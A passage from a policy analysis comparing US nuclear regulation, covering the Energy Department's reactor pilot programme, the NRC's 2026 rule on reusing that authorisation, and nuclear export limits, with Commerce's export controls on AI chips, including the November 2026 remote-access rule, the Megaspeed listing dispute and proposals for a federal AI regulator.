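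This direction worked well when someone in the executive branch noticed a problem, but it took three years to reach CGN's small purchases and almost two to reach non-nuclear deuterium. It also depended on the NRC's agreement. Section 126 lets the President authorise an export that the commission has refused to license, but it has no provision for the President to suspend a general licence against the commission's wishes.

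## Reactors authorised by the Energy Department: a second route to approval at home

The Trump administration has also changed how the NRC and the Energy Department divide domestic reactor approvals. Since 2025, a company with a new reactor design has been able to ask the department to approve a test reactor. Under a rule the NRC completed in October 2026, the company can then use that approval to support its application for a commercial licence.

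### The older division

A company normally needs an NRC licence to sell electricity from a reactor. The Energy Department judges the safety of most of its own reactors, such as those at its national laboratories, without the NRC. Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026) explains that the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, can authorise reactors for military use under section 91(b) of the Atomic Energy Act.

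Congress also made the division depend on a reactor's purpose. Section 202 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gives the NRC authority over the Energy Department's newer demonstration reactors if they supply an electric utility or are run to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. This test is hard to apply to a private company's prototype, because the company may run the reactor only for research but funds that research in the hope of selling copies of the reactor.

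### The 2025 orders and the pilot programme

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed several executive orders on nuclear power. Two of them changed how companies get new reactors approved:

- Executive Order 14301 told the Energy Department to start a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories. The goal was for at least three advanced reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.
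- Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to rewrite its regulations. Among other things, it called for a faster path to approval for designs that the Energy or Defense departments had already tested.

In August 2025 the department chose eleven projects from ten companies. Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor* lists the companies as Aalo Atomics, Antares Nuclear, Atomic Alchemy, Deep Fission, Last Energy, Natura Resources, Oklo (with two projects), Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy and Valar Atomics.

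Valar's Ward 250 reactor in Utah shows how the department's review works. Valar had to write a safety analysis for the department to approve. According to POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026), the department approved a preliminary version in February 2026 and the final one on April 23. The department then had to check that the reactor was ready to operate. Ward 250 reached criticality on June 18 and became the first reactor built and run outside the national laboratories with the department's authorisation.

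Antares had been first in the programme, on June 4, with its Mark-0 reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. Deployable Energy, which was not in the original group, came third with its Unity reactor, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced that the President's goal had been met. By early July, Aalo's Aalo-X reactor had followed, according to another Department of Energy (2026) announcement.

The Antares, Valar and Aalo reactors reached only what the department described as "zero-power" criticality, meaning that they produced almost no heat. New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026) explains that such a test checks the physics of the core without needing coolant to flow through it. Valar said in May that it was aiming for power operations by July 4, and it had begun raising the reactor's power by its June announcement. Antares expected to start producing electricity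 in late 2027, according to AP's *Energy Department says advanced nuclear reactor first to reach critical milestone* (2026).

### What an applicant may cite

The NRC (2026) proposed its rule on April 2. Under its existing regulations, companies could show that the safety features of a new kind of reactor would work either through some combination of analysis, tests and operating experience or by testing a prototype. The proposal added a third option, using information from a design that the Energy or Defense Department had authorised.

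An applicant who wanted to do this would have to take four steps:

1. Show that the Energy or Defense Department had authorised the earlier reactor.
2. Show that the reactor had been through testing and had "demonstrated the ability to function safely".
3. Identify how the earlier authorisation satisfied particular NRC regulations.
4. Explain how any changes met the NRC's requirements, including changes to the design, the site, the hazards or the assumptions behind the safety analysis.

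The NRC expected not to need to repeat a technical review if the other department's review had the same scope. In a press release that month, it added that its use of the earlier review would depend on how well the applicant showed that the information met the licensing requirements.

Suppose Valar applies to build a commercial plant based on Ward 250. POWER gives the test reactor's initial rating as 100 kilowatts of heat and says the design can be scaled up to 5 megawatts of electricity. Because a power plant always produces more heat than electricity, the larger version would have to remove more than fifty times as much heat. The work would probably divide like this:

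| Issue | What Valar could reuse | What the NRC would still review |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of the core | Test results and Energy's review, if the core and fuel are the same | Whether any changes affect the results |
| Cooling | Results at the power levels the tests reached | Whether cooling works at the higher power |
| Earthquakes, floods and nearby residents | Little, unless the plant is on the same site | The new site |
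| Wear over decades | Some data on materials | Whether safety features last for the plant's lifetime |
| Environmental effects | Earlier studies, where relevant | The NRC's own duties under environmental law |

The proposal did not specify how much testing was enough to show that a reactor could "function safely". This could matter a great deal because, according to Rigzone, the Energy Department said that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". Valar was more accurate in saying that "criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering." The Mark-0 test ran at almost no power, so it cannot confirm that the reactor would operate safely at full power.

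### The final rule

The NRC announced the final rule on October 22, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, the rule takes effect thirty days after publication in the Federal Register, which the NRC expected the following week. A month later, an NRC notice still described the rule as "being published separately".

The commission made one important change. The April text joined the new option to the two older ones with the word "or", so an applicant could have met the requirement, at least on a literal reading, with an application that included "consideration of relevant information" from the earlier reactor. Two groups opposed to nuclear power, Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), joined several others in objecting that the proposal changed the safety standard, and the wording gave them grounds to object.

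In the final version, the NRC put the option in a separate subsection. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC did this to make clear that safety standards would stay the same. An applicant can still cite the earlier authorisation as evidence, but must explain how that authorisation satisfies the original requirement.

The NRC also softened its description of Trump's order. In April it wrote that its review "shall focus solely" on risks from the new use of a reactor and not revisit risks that the other departments had already addressed. In October it changed "shall" to "should". This fits the NRC's assurance that it will still review each application independently, but the new wording does not specify what staff should do if they doubt one of the Energy Department's findings.

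The guidance that the NRC issued on November 23 may not settle this either. It is a voluntary guide to the main safety requirements for applicants, but it does not cover all of them, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* describes a draft that covered ten topics, including security, fire protection and emergency preparedness. The draft instructed NRC staff to "leverage" earlier authorisations on each topic but did not prescribe how.

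### The case for the second route

Supporters want to avoid repeating the same review. If the Energy Department's specialists have already checked a calculation and a working reactor has confirmed it, the NRC has little reason to start again. Test results can also give the NRC better evidence than a design on paper.

The Energy Department and the NRC have tried to coordinate their reviews. An October 2025 addendum to their cooperation agreement lets NRC staff observe the department's reviews and receive its safety analyses, according to Perkins Coie. The NRC can therefore learn about a design, and notice gaps in the department's review, before the company applies for a commercial licence.

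The pilot programme has made demonstrations faster. Valar's founder, Isaiah Taylor, said that the Utah site was still empty nine months before Ward 250 reached criticality. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called Mark-0 the first new privately developed reactor cooled by something other than ordinary water to reach criticality in the United States in more than four decades.

There is less evidence that commercial licensing will be faster. The NRC expected savings but could not usefully estimate them, because they depend on how many companies apply and how closely the earlier reviews match its own requirements. FedScoop names Valar, Deep Fission and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, among the rule's supporters. The two companies, both in the pilot programme, would benefit from the rule.

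The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) supported the rule's aim but told the NRC that efficiency was not enough. It wanted the new path to "visibly reinforce" the NRC's independence, partly so the reform would survive a change of administration.

### The case against

Critics worry about leaving safety decisions to a department that wants the projects to succeed. Trump's order gave the Energy Department a target and a date before it had chosen the projects. Wright presented the first success as proof that removing regulatory barriers was working. A department in this position has a reason to settle doubtful questions in the developer's favour.

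The first tests probably posed little danger to the public, because small reactors running at almost no power build up very little radioactive material. For the same reason, the tests are a poor guide to how strict the Energy Department would be with a larger reactor.

A related worry is that companies will choose the easier reviewer. The law firm Perkins Coie told developers they could "offload" early technical and regulatory risk to a federal programme and use the resulting data as a "shortcut" through NRC licensing. The firm was advertising its expertise, but its advice is fair evidence of how companies see the choice. The advice does not show that the Energy Department's review is weaker, since reviewing a small test reactor should take less time than reviewing a commercial plant.

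Companies that want to sell power to the public will still have to go through the NRC. Radiant, a company in the pilot programme, has applied to the NRC for a licence to receive and store fuel at a site in Tennessee. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) notes that Radiant would need separate licences for later stages, which may include fuelling and testing reactors there.

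Companies can also build reactors for the military. In August 2026 the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run small reactors at its bases, according to ExecutiveGov. A company could therefore earn money from a design that the Defense Department had authorised, and later cite the operating data in an application to the NRC.

Some commenters on the rule thought the departments' standards might not match the NRC's. FedScoop reports concerns about different risk limits, different approaches to containing radiation, and classified data that the public could not examine. The sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies from Oregon and New York.

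The NRC replied that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review." This is a good legal answer, but an independent review needs people who can find mistakes in the Energy Department's work. The NRC has been losing staff faster than usual, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people who had left were the most senior and experienced. With fewer experts, the NRC has more use for the Energy Department's reviews but is less able to question them.

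The NRC is also narrowing the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviews reactor applications. Under a rule published on November 17, the committee would do only the reviews that the NRC considers legally necessary and would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the rule reflected the committee's mission. But the committee might review less of a design if the NRC decided that an issue was no longer novel because the Energy Department had already dealt with it.

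### Is this the old conflict again?

Before 2025 the Energy Department mainly authorised reactors for its own work. It now promotes private reactor designs and approves the first test reactors that use them. This brings it closer to the combined role of promoter and regulator that helped lead Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

The main difference is that the NRC still decides whether to license the commercial plant. Its staff can examine test results and ask for more, so it has long accepted results from manufacturers, who have an even stronger interest in approval than the department does. Using the department's results in the same way would not recreate the old conflict. The conflict would return if the NRC accepted, without checking the reasons, the department's conclusion that a design was safe, because a department that promotes nuclear power would then have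 made part of the safety decision for a commercial plant.

Trump's order pushes the NRC in that direction, and the NRC is also less independent of the White House than it was when it refused the fuel for India. A February 2025 order extended White House review of regulations to independent agencies, and the NRC submitted the April proposal for that review. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms*, a critique of efforts to speed up nuclear projects, that such political pressure will lead regulators to accept more risk to the public. Their argument is plausible, but the first commercial applications under the new rule will be a better test of it.

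The NRC could answer much of the criticism by publishing, for each application, which of the Energy Department's findings it accepted and how it checked them. The NRC is using a decision that the Energy Department made for a somewhat different purpose, so it needs to know what the department did not consider. The same applies in reverse when the Energy Department relies on NRC plant clearances for foreign engineers.

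### Exporting a reactor approved this way

The Energy Department's approval of a test reactor does not permit its developer to export anything. The new rule amends the NRC's domestic licensing regulations (Parts 50 and 53) but not the export regulations in Parts 110 and 810. To sell the reactor abroad, the developer would need the same permissions as any other exporter: NRC approval for the reactor and its fuel, Part 810 authorisation for the design, and possibly Commerce approval for the turbine. The buyer's country would still need a 123 agreement with the United States.

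Exports of the fuel could be subject to stricter limits than exports of ordinary reactor fuel. New Atlas reports that Antares uses uranium enriched to 19.75 percent. Under the formula in Part 110, an export of this uranium that needs a specific licence would also require a 123 agreement if it exceeded about 77 grams. At 5 percent enrichment, the threshold would be 1.2 kilograms.

Export controls could restrict the work of the company's foreign employees even before it exports any equipment. The general authorization for foreign engineers at NRC-licensed plants would not cover a test reactor that has only the Energy Department's approval. The company would probably need a specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy before an Indian or Chinese engineer could work with its controlled technology. The Secretary would then decide on access to a design that his own department had chosen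 for its pilot programme.

The company could also apply for an export licence before the NRC had reviewed the design for use in the United States. Part 110 does not require a domestic licence, and since the Philippine case the NRC has not reviewed whether exported reactors are safe for people in the buyer's country. Many foreign buyers would probably insist on a design that the NRC had licensed for use in the United States. If a buyer did not, the only American safety review might be the Energy Department's review of a much smaller test reactor.

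## AI chips: who controls them now and who might

A company needs a federal licence to run a power reactor in the United States and a separate one to export a reactor. No federal agency licenses the use of AI chips within the country, but BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, decides which foreign buyers may have the most powerful ones.

### Which chips and buyers need a licence

BIS controls chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sorts them mainly by speed. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips*, which describes the rules of January 2025. These controls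 also apply to slower chips that have a TPP of at least 1,600 and are fast enough for their size, and to computers that contain any of these chips.

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI processors in Taiwan, so many of them could reach foreign buyers without entering the United States. BIS still controls them because its rules cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

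Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company anywhere if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A rule that took effect on November 19 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a higher risk that buyers would divert chips. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries, but their suppliers must report to BIS every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies the government has already approved.

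The November rule also deals with renting chips. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could often rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. These countries and their neighbours became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had long advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

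An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in the embargoed countries or Macau. That is the combined power of 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold, or of far fewer top-end chips. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work together, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by renting from several of them. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

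The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts renting too much capacity to Chinese companies, its operator must get BIS's permission, even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that data centres already providing significant computing power to such companies must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect if they want to continue.

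As with deuterium, the need for a licence can depend on what the buyer does with the goods. But BIS has done more with chips to stop exporters from relying on a buyer's silence, although a customer who lies well could still obtain them. WilmerHale's lawyers think the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a violation if a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes such a refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

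The rules now treat similar uses of the same chips quite differently:

| What a company wants to do | Does it need a BIS licence? |
|---|---|
| Train an AI model on its own chips in Virginia | No |
| Sell chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia | Yes, since November 19 |
| Sell chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia, for American customers | No, but the supplier must report |
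| Sell chips to a Japanese data centre with only Japanese customers | No |
| Sell chips to a Japanese data centre that will rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company | Yes, since November 19 |
| Rent chips in Virginia to a Chinese company | Apparently not under the November rule, which covers chips sent abroad |

BIS may not have the power to control renting. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it that power explicitly, but Congress has not done so. WilmerHale doubts whether the 2018 law supports every part of the new rule. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence in some of these cases, such as when a Chinese company would use more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. Some of them had presumably relied on BIS's own advice about cloud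 computing, which would give them a good argument against a penalty.

### The 2025 framework on AI diffusion

The November rule formally replaced a much broader one from the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the Biden rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The Biden rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with different treatment for three groups of countries.

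Eighteen allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, could have received chips almost freely. BIS would have continued to presume denial for countries under an arms embargo. Every other country would have had an allocation of chips. BIS would have presumed approval until the country reached its allocation, and denied applications after that. Small orders would not have counted toward the allocation. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), each buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year through small orders, more than twice the amount that now triggers the rule on renting.

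Large cloud companies could have applied for one approval to build data centres in many countries. They would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could have put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. American companies would also have had to keep half of their controlled chips in the United States.

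The framework controlled some AI models as well as chips. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. BIS wanted companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. Models with published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published ones.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) warned that BIS lacked clear legal authority over the transfer of AI systems. The committee thought an American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence. The ENFORCE Act would have given BIS that authority, but Congress did not pass it, and BIS claimed the authority under the 2018 law instead. In November 2026 it did much the same with renting, where Congress had also considered spelling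 out the power but had not.

The framework would also have given BIS some control over who trained models abroad. A buyer in an allied country would have had to promise not to let companies based outside the allied group rent its chips to train the most powerful closed models, unless BIS agreed. American companies training models at home would have had no such duty.

Exporters were supposed to comply from May 15, 2025. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told its officers not to enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the earlier controls on chips for China and most of the Middle East stayed in force. The framework remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS then removed it, along with the control on model weights,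 which it did not replace.

### Sales to China and the dispute over Megaspeed

Executive Order 12981 lets the State, Defense and Energy departments appeal Commerce's decisions on individual export licence applications, including those for chips. It gives them no similar right when Commerce declines to write a rule or add a company to its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations. Since 2025, the main disagreements about AI chips have been over these rules and listings.

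President Trump himself decided one of the largest questions, whether to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. His administration announced in 2025 that it would loosen controls on those sales. In *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, published by Axios, Caputo and Curi (2026) describe the H200 as older but still powerful and write that Trump agreed to the sales in exchange for a 25 percent tariff. Nvidia had argued that such sales would keep China dependent on American chips and discourage it from developing its own. Officials could have weighed that security argument in an ordinary review. The tariff is harder to fit into one because it doesn't change what a Chinese buyer can do with the chips.

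Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. BIS began investigating in 2024 whether the company was diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls.

A committee decides whether to add a company to the Entity List, according to Curi and Caputo's *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (2026). Commerce leads the committee, whose other members are State, Defense and Energy, and Treasury gives its views when appropriate. On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that Commerce had not listed Megaspeed, even though Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted it listed for months. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting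 Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Caputo and Curi, citing interviews with six unnamed sources, report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on November 5, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that restrictions would start a trade war with China. After Trump decided against him, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed, but would not immediately comment on the rest.

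The details may be wrong, because unnamed officials in a dispute between departments have reasons to make the other side look bad. But other evidence supports the general picture. Bessent made his complaint in public, and Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List since October 2025. It had also held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

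Commerce then acted twice within nine days. On November 15 it released the rule on renting, and on November 23 it added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. By then the subject was a public scandal. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China, which China denies. (Nvidia reinstated him on the day of the listing.)

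The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is the best official evidence of who made the decision. In it, the bureau described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this as a sign of how divided the government was. Treasury is not among the departments that can review licence applications under the 1995 order. The White House and Treasury had used Commerce's legal authority to issue a rule that Commerce apparently did not want responsibility for.

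The Megaspeed listing may also be narrower than it looks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that Commerce omitted a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. He thought Megaspeed could still buy Nvidia's processors almost as freely as before, because they come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware replied that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the most powerful processors, but McGuire's point probably matters more for slower ones.

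The White House therefore seems to have made the main decisions of 2025 and 2026, but if Axios's sources are right, Trump needed more than six months to get his own department to carry one out. Oddly, Carter took only about five weeks to overrule an independent commission on Tarapur. We can infer little from these decisions about ordinary licence applications, which the agencies may still handle in the usual way. Members of Congress from both parties have since asked Nvidia and Commerce for records or testimony. Lutnick has agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

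### What export law does not cover

An American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford and train any model it likes in the United States without BIS's permission. The deemed-export rules may limit the controlled technology it shares with foreign employees, but they do not limit the size of a training run or what the finished model can do. BIS could not easily extend its rules to limit either, because the 2018 law is about exports.

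Other federal oversight is mostly voluntary. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study advanced AI, and the following year OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. Trump's Executive Order 14409 on AI includes some national security measures but rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

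The government can still pressure a company. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. But the intervention targeted one company and did not require other developers to apply for anything.

Some states have passed their own AI laws. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require a licence to train a model or own chips.

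### Where a regulator might go

Proposals for a federal AI regulator differ in where they would put it. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants an independent commission. In December 2024, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney proposed an office inside the Commerce Department. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a new cabinet department.

| | ControlAI | Romney and others | Sanders and Casar |
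|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Independent commission | Office in the Commerce Department | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Trigger for models | 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus broad or dangerous abilities | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, adjusted each year |
| Power over training | Licence before training | Reporting, and review before release | Pause at first, then federal permission |
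| Power over chips | Licence for data centres above 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second | Oversight of chips and cloud services | Can order systems offline; no chip licence in the sponsors' summary |
| Stated relation to BIS | None | Must coordinate with BIS | None; export controls appear as foreign policy |
| Status | Not a bill | Lapsed in January 2025 | In committee |

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the AI Safety Institute into a regulator outside the Commerce Department. The President would nominate its commissioners, with roughly equal numbers from each party, and fees from the companies it regulated would fund it. Developers would need a licence to train a large model, and another kind of licence would cover products built on licensed models. A separate board could order a company to shut down a dangerous model.

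The proposal's data-centre licence would overlap most with BIS's work. Operators would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were, and BIS now expects much the same of foreign data centres that buy American chips. A company with data centres in Virginia and Malaysia could therefore have to satisfy two agencies about the same customer, and the proposal has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them.

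The Romney bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a new under secretary of Commerce. The office would have looked for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and reviewed models before their developers released them. The bill covered models that were broadly capable, or designed for work in fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber security. It covered them only if they were accessible to users in the United States, so a model that an American company offered only abroad might have escaped review.

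This bill came closest to connecting domestic safety with export control. It defined the chips it covered by BIS's export classifications, so companies would not have needed to learn a second set of definitions. The office would have had to work with eight agencies, including BIS and the NNSA, and each would have had to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The coordination clause has no rule for settling disagreements, but the office and BIS would both have answered to the Secretary of Commerce. Having the same supervisor could have made decisions faster, but it would also have made the safety office depend on the official whom other departments accuse of delaying action on Megaspeed.

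The two plans also define a large data centre very differently. The Romney bill set the figure at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, a thousand times higher than ControlAI's. A simple calculation shows what each figure means for training:

time needed = operations in the training run ÷ operations per second

A data centre at the Romney threshold could in theory do the bill's 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than twelve days. One at ControlAI's threshold would need more than three years to do 10<sup>25</sup> operations. BIS's limit for renting, 12 million TPP, falls between them. It equals about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second with 8-bit numbers, enough to do 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 77 days. Real training is slower, because chips spend much of their time below full speed.

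ControlAI's figure would cover data centres with only about 170 chips, if each chip were at BIS's 4,800 threshold. This makes sense if developers might spread a training run over many small sites, but it would also cover many cloud companies that could not train a frontier model alone. A developer in the United States would need a licence for a run that a Chinese company could, in theory, complete within a few months on rented chips just below BIS's limit.

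Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would put advanced AI testing in the Energy Department. The department has national laboratories and long experience with classified weapons work, which would help it test models for nuclear or biological risks. It also advises Commerce on export controls for dual-use items, but it does not license chips.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

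Sanders and Casar's bill would go further than any of these. Developers could not train or modify models above the threshold until the new department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, so slow hiring would prolong the pause. After that, companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined broadly as AI that surpasses people at most kinds of thinking or could overpower humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

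In October, Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the federal government block the release of models that could cause mass casualties or severe economic harm. Developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation. The bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer. As reported, Anthropic's draft would not require a licence for chips.

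Other senators made proposals that autumn. Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan for enforceable safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to Krishnan (2026), *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*. None of these proposals has become law, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

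Some members of Congress want to change how chip exports are controlled without creating a new regulator. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions* bill, whose supporters include the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen, would order the head of BIS to require licences for certain chips. Commerce would remain in charge but have less choice about whether to require licences. That limit may appeal to more members after the Megaspeed dispute, though Commerce could still grant the licences.

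### Do the proposals use the nuclear precedent?

ControlAI models its process for choosing commissioners on the Securities and Exchange Commission and its fees on the Food and Drug Administration. It does not mention the NRC, although the independent commission it proposes would look quite similar. It recognises that taking the institute out of Commerce would have drawbacks, and suggests that Congress could instead create a body to coordinate several agencies, like the committee that reviews foreign investment. That is its only suggestion about dividing authority, and it does not apply the idea to chip exports.

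*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, refers to nuclear law only when discussing punishment. Sanders and Casar compare their maximum sentence of 20 years in prison with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence, but they would not give the new department a role in deciding who gets chips.

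Of the three bills, only the Romney bill names BIS, and it calls for coordination without describing how the agencies would reach a decision. Its sponsors included the NNSA among the coordinating agencies, presumably for the agency's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The bill's findings do not mention the NNSA's experience of sharing export control with the NRC and Commerce.

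## Dividing authority over AI chips: six decisions and the limits of the comparison

The proposals for an AI regulator leave open how it would work with BIS. Congress would have to make at least six decisions about this, and the nuclear agencies have tried more than one approach to most of them.

An invented example can show what each decision would change. Fernhill, an American developer, trains a model on 100,000 chips in Ohio and ships another 20,000 to its subsidiary in Malaysia. It also lets the subsidiary's engineers, some of them Chinese citizens, log in to the Ohio data centre to work on the model. If each chip is exactly at BIS's threshold of 4,800 TPP, the Ohio chips could in theory do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 19 days and the Malaysian chips in about 96, so the subsidiary could train a very large model by itself.

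Fernhill would need little permission for this today. It needs no licence to train the model. The shipment falls under BIS's exemption for companies with American headquarters, though the supplier must report it. The engineers may need a licence to see some controlled technology, but BIS no longer controls model weights. BIS's November rule on renting does not apply to the engineers, because they work for an American company.

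### One agency or several

Congress could put one agency in charge of all three parts of the transaction, or it could leave the shipment under BIS and have a safety regulator oversee the training run.

American nuclear exporters have long complained about dealing with several agencies. Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus wrote *Nuclear Export Controls* (2012) for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby. It compares the American system with those of four competitors, using foreign law as of June 2011.

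| Country | Who licensed nuclear exports | Processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | One federal service, with technical advice from the state nuclear company | Up to 45 days for a single export |
| South Korea | One ministry for nuclear items, another for dual-use items | Generally 15 days |
| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | 90 days |
| France | An office in the economy ministry, with an interagency committee for sensitive cases | 9 months |
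| United States | NRC, Energy, Commerce and State | Commerce: 45–60 days; Energy: 6–14 months; NRC: a year or more for first exports |

The comparison is less damaging to the American system than it looks. Most of the foreign figures are limits or standard periods set by governments, while the figures for Energy and the NRC are actual processing times. France had one main licensing office and still allowed nine months. Commerce, one of the four American agencies, was faster than Japan's standard period. The number of agencies therefore explains only part of the delay, and Glasgow and colleagues also blamed understaffing at the Energy Department.

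Some foreign rules were stricter too. Russia required a licence to ship even minor reactor parts to the European Union. South Korea wanted to approve any transfer of its technology from the buyer to a third country, whereas American technology could often move between trusted countries without new permission. The study measured the burden on exporters and did not compare how well the systems kept technology out of weapons programmes.

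The Obama administration tried to merge much of American export licensing. Defense Secretary Robert Gates (2010), in *Export-Control Reform*, complained that exporters with weak applications went "forum shopping" among agencies. A company might need two licences for one purchase order and get only one. He proposed one licensing agency, one list of controlled items, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system.

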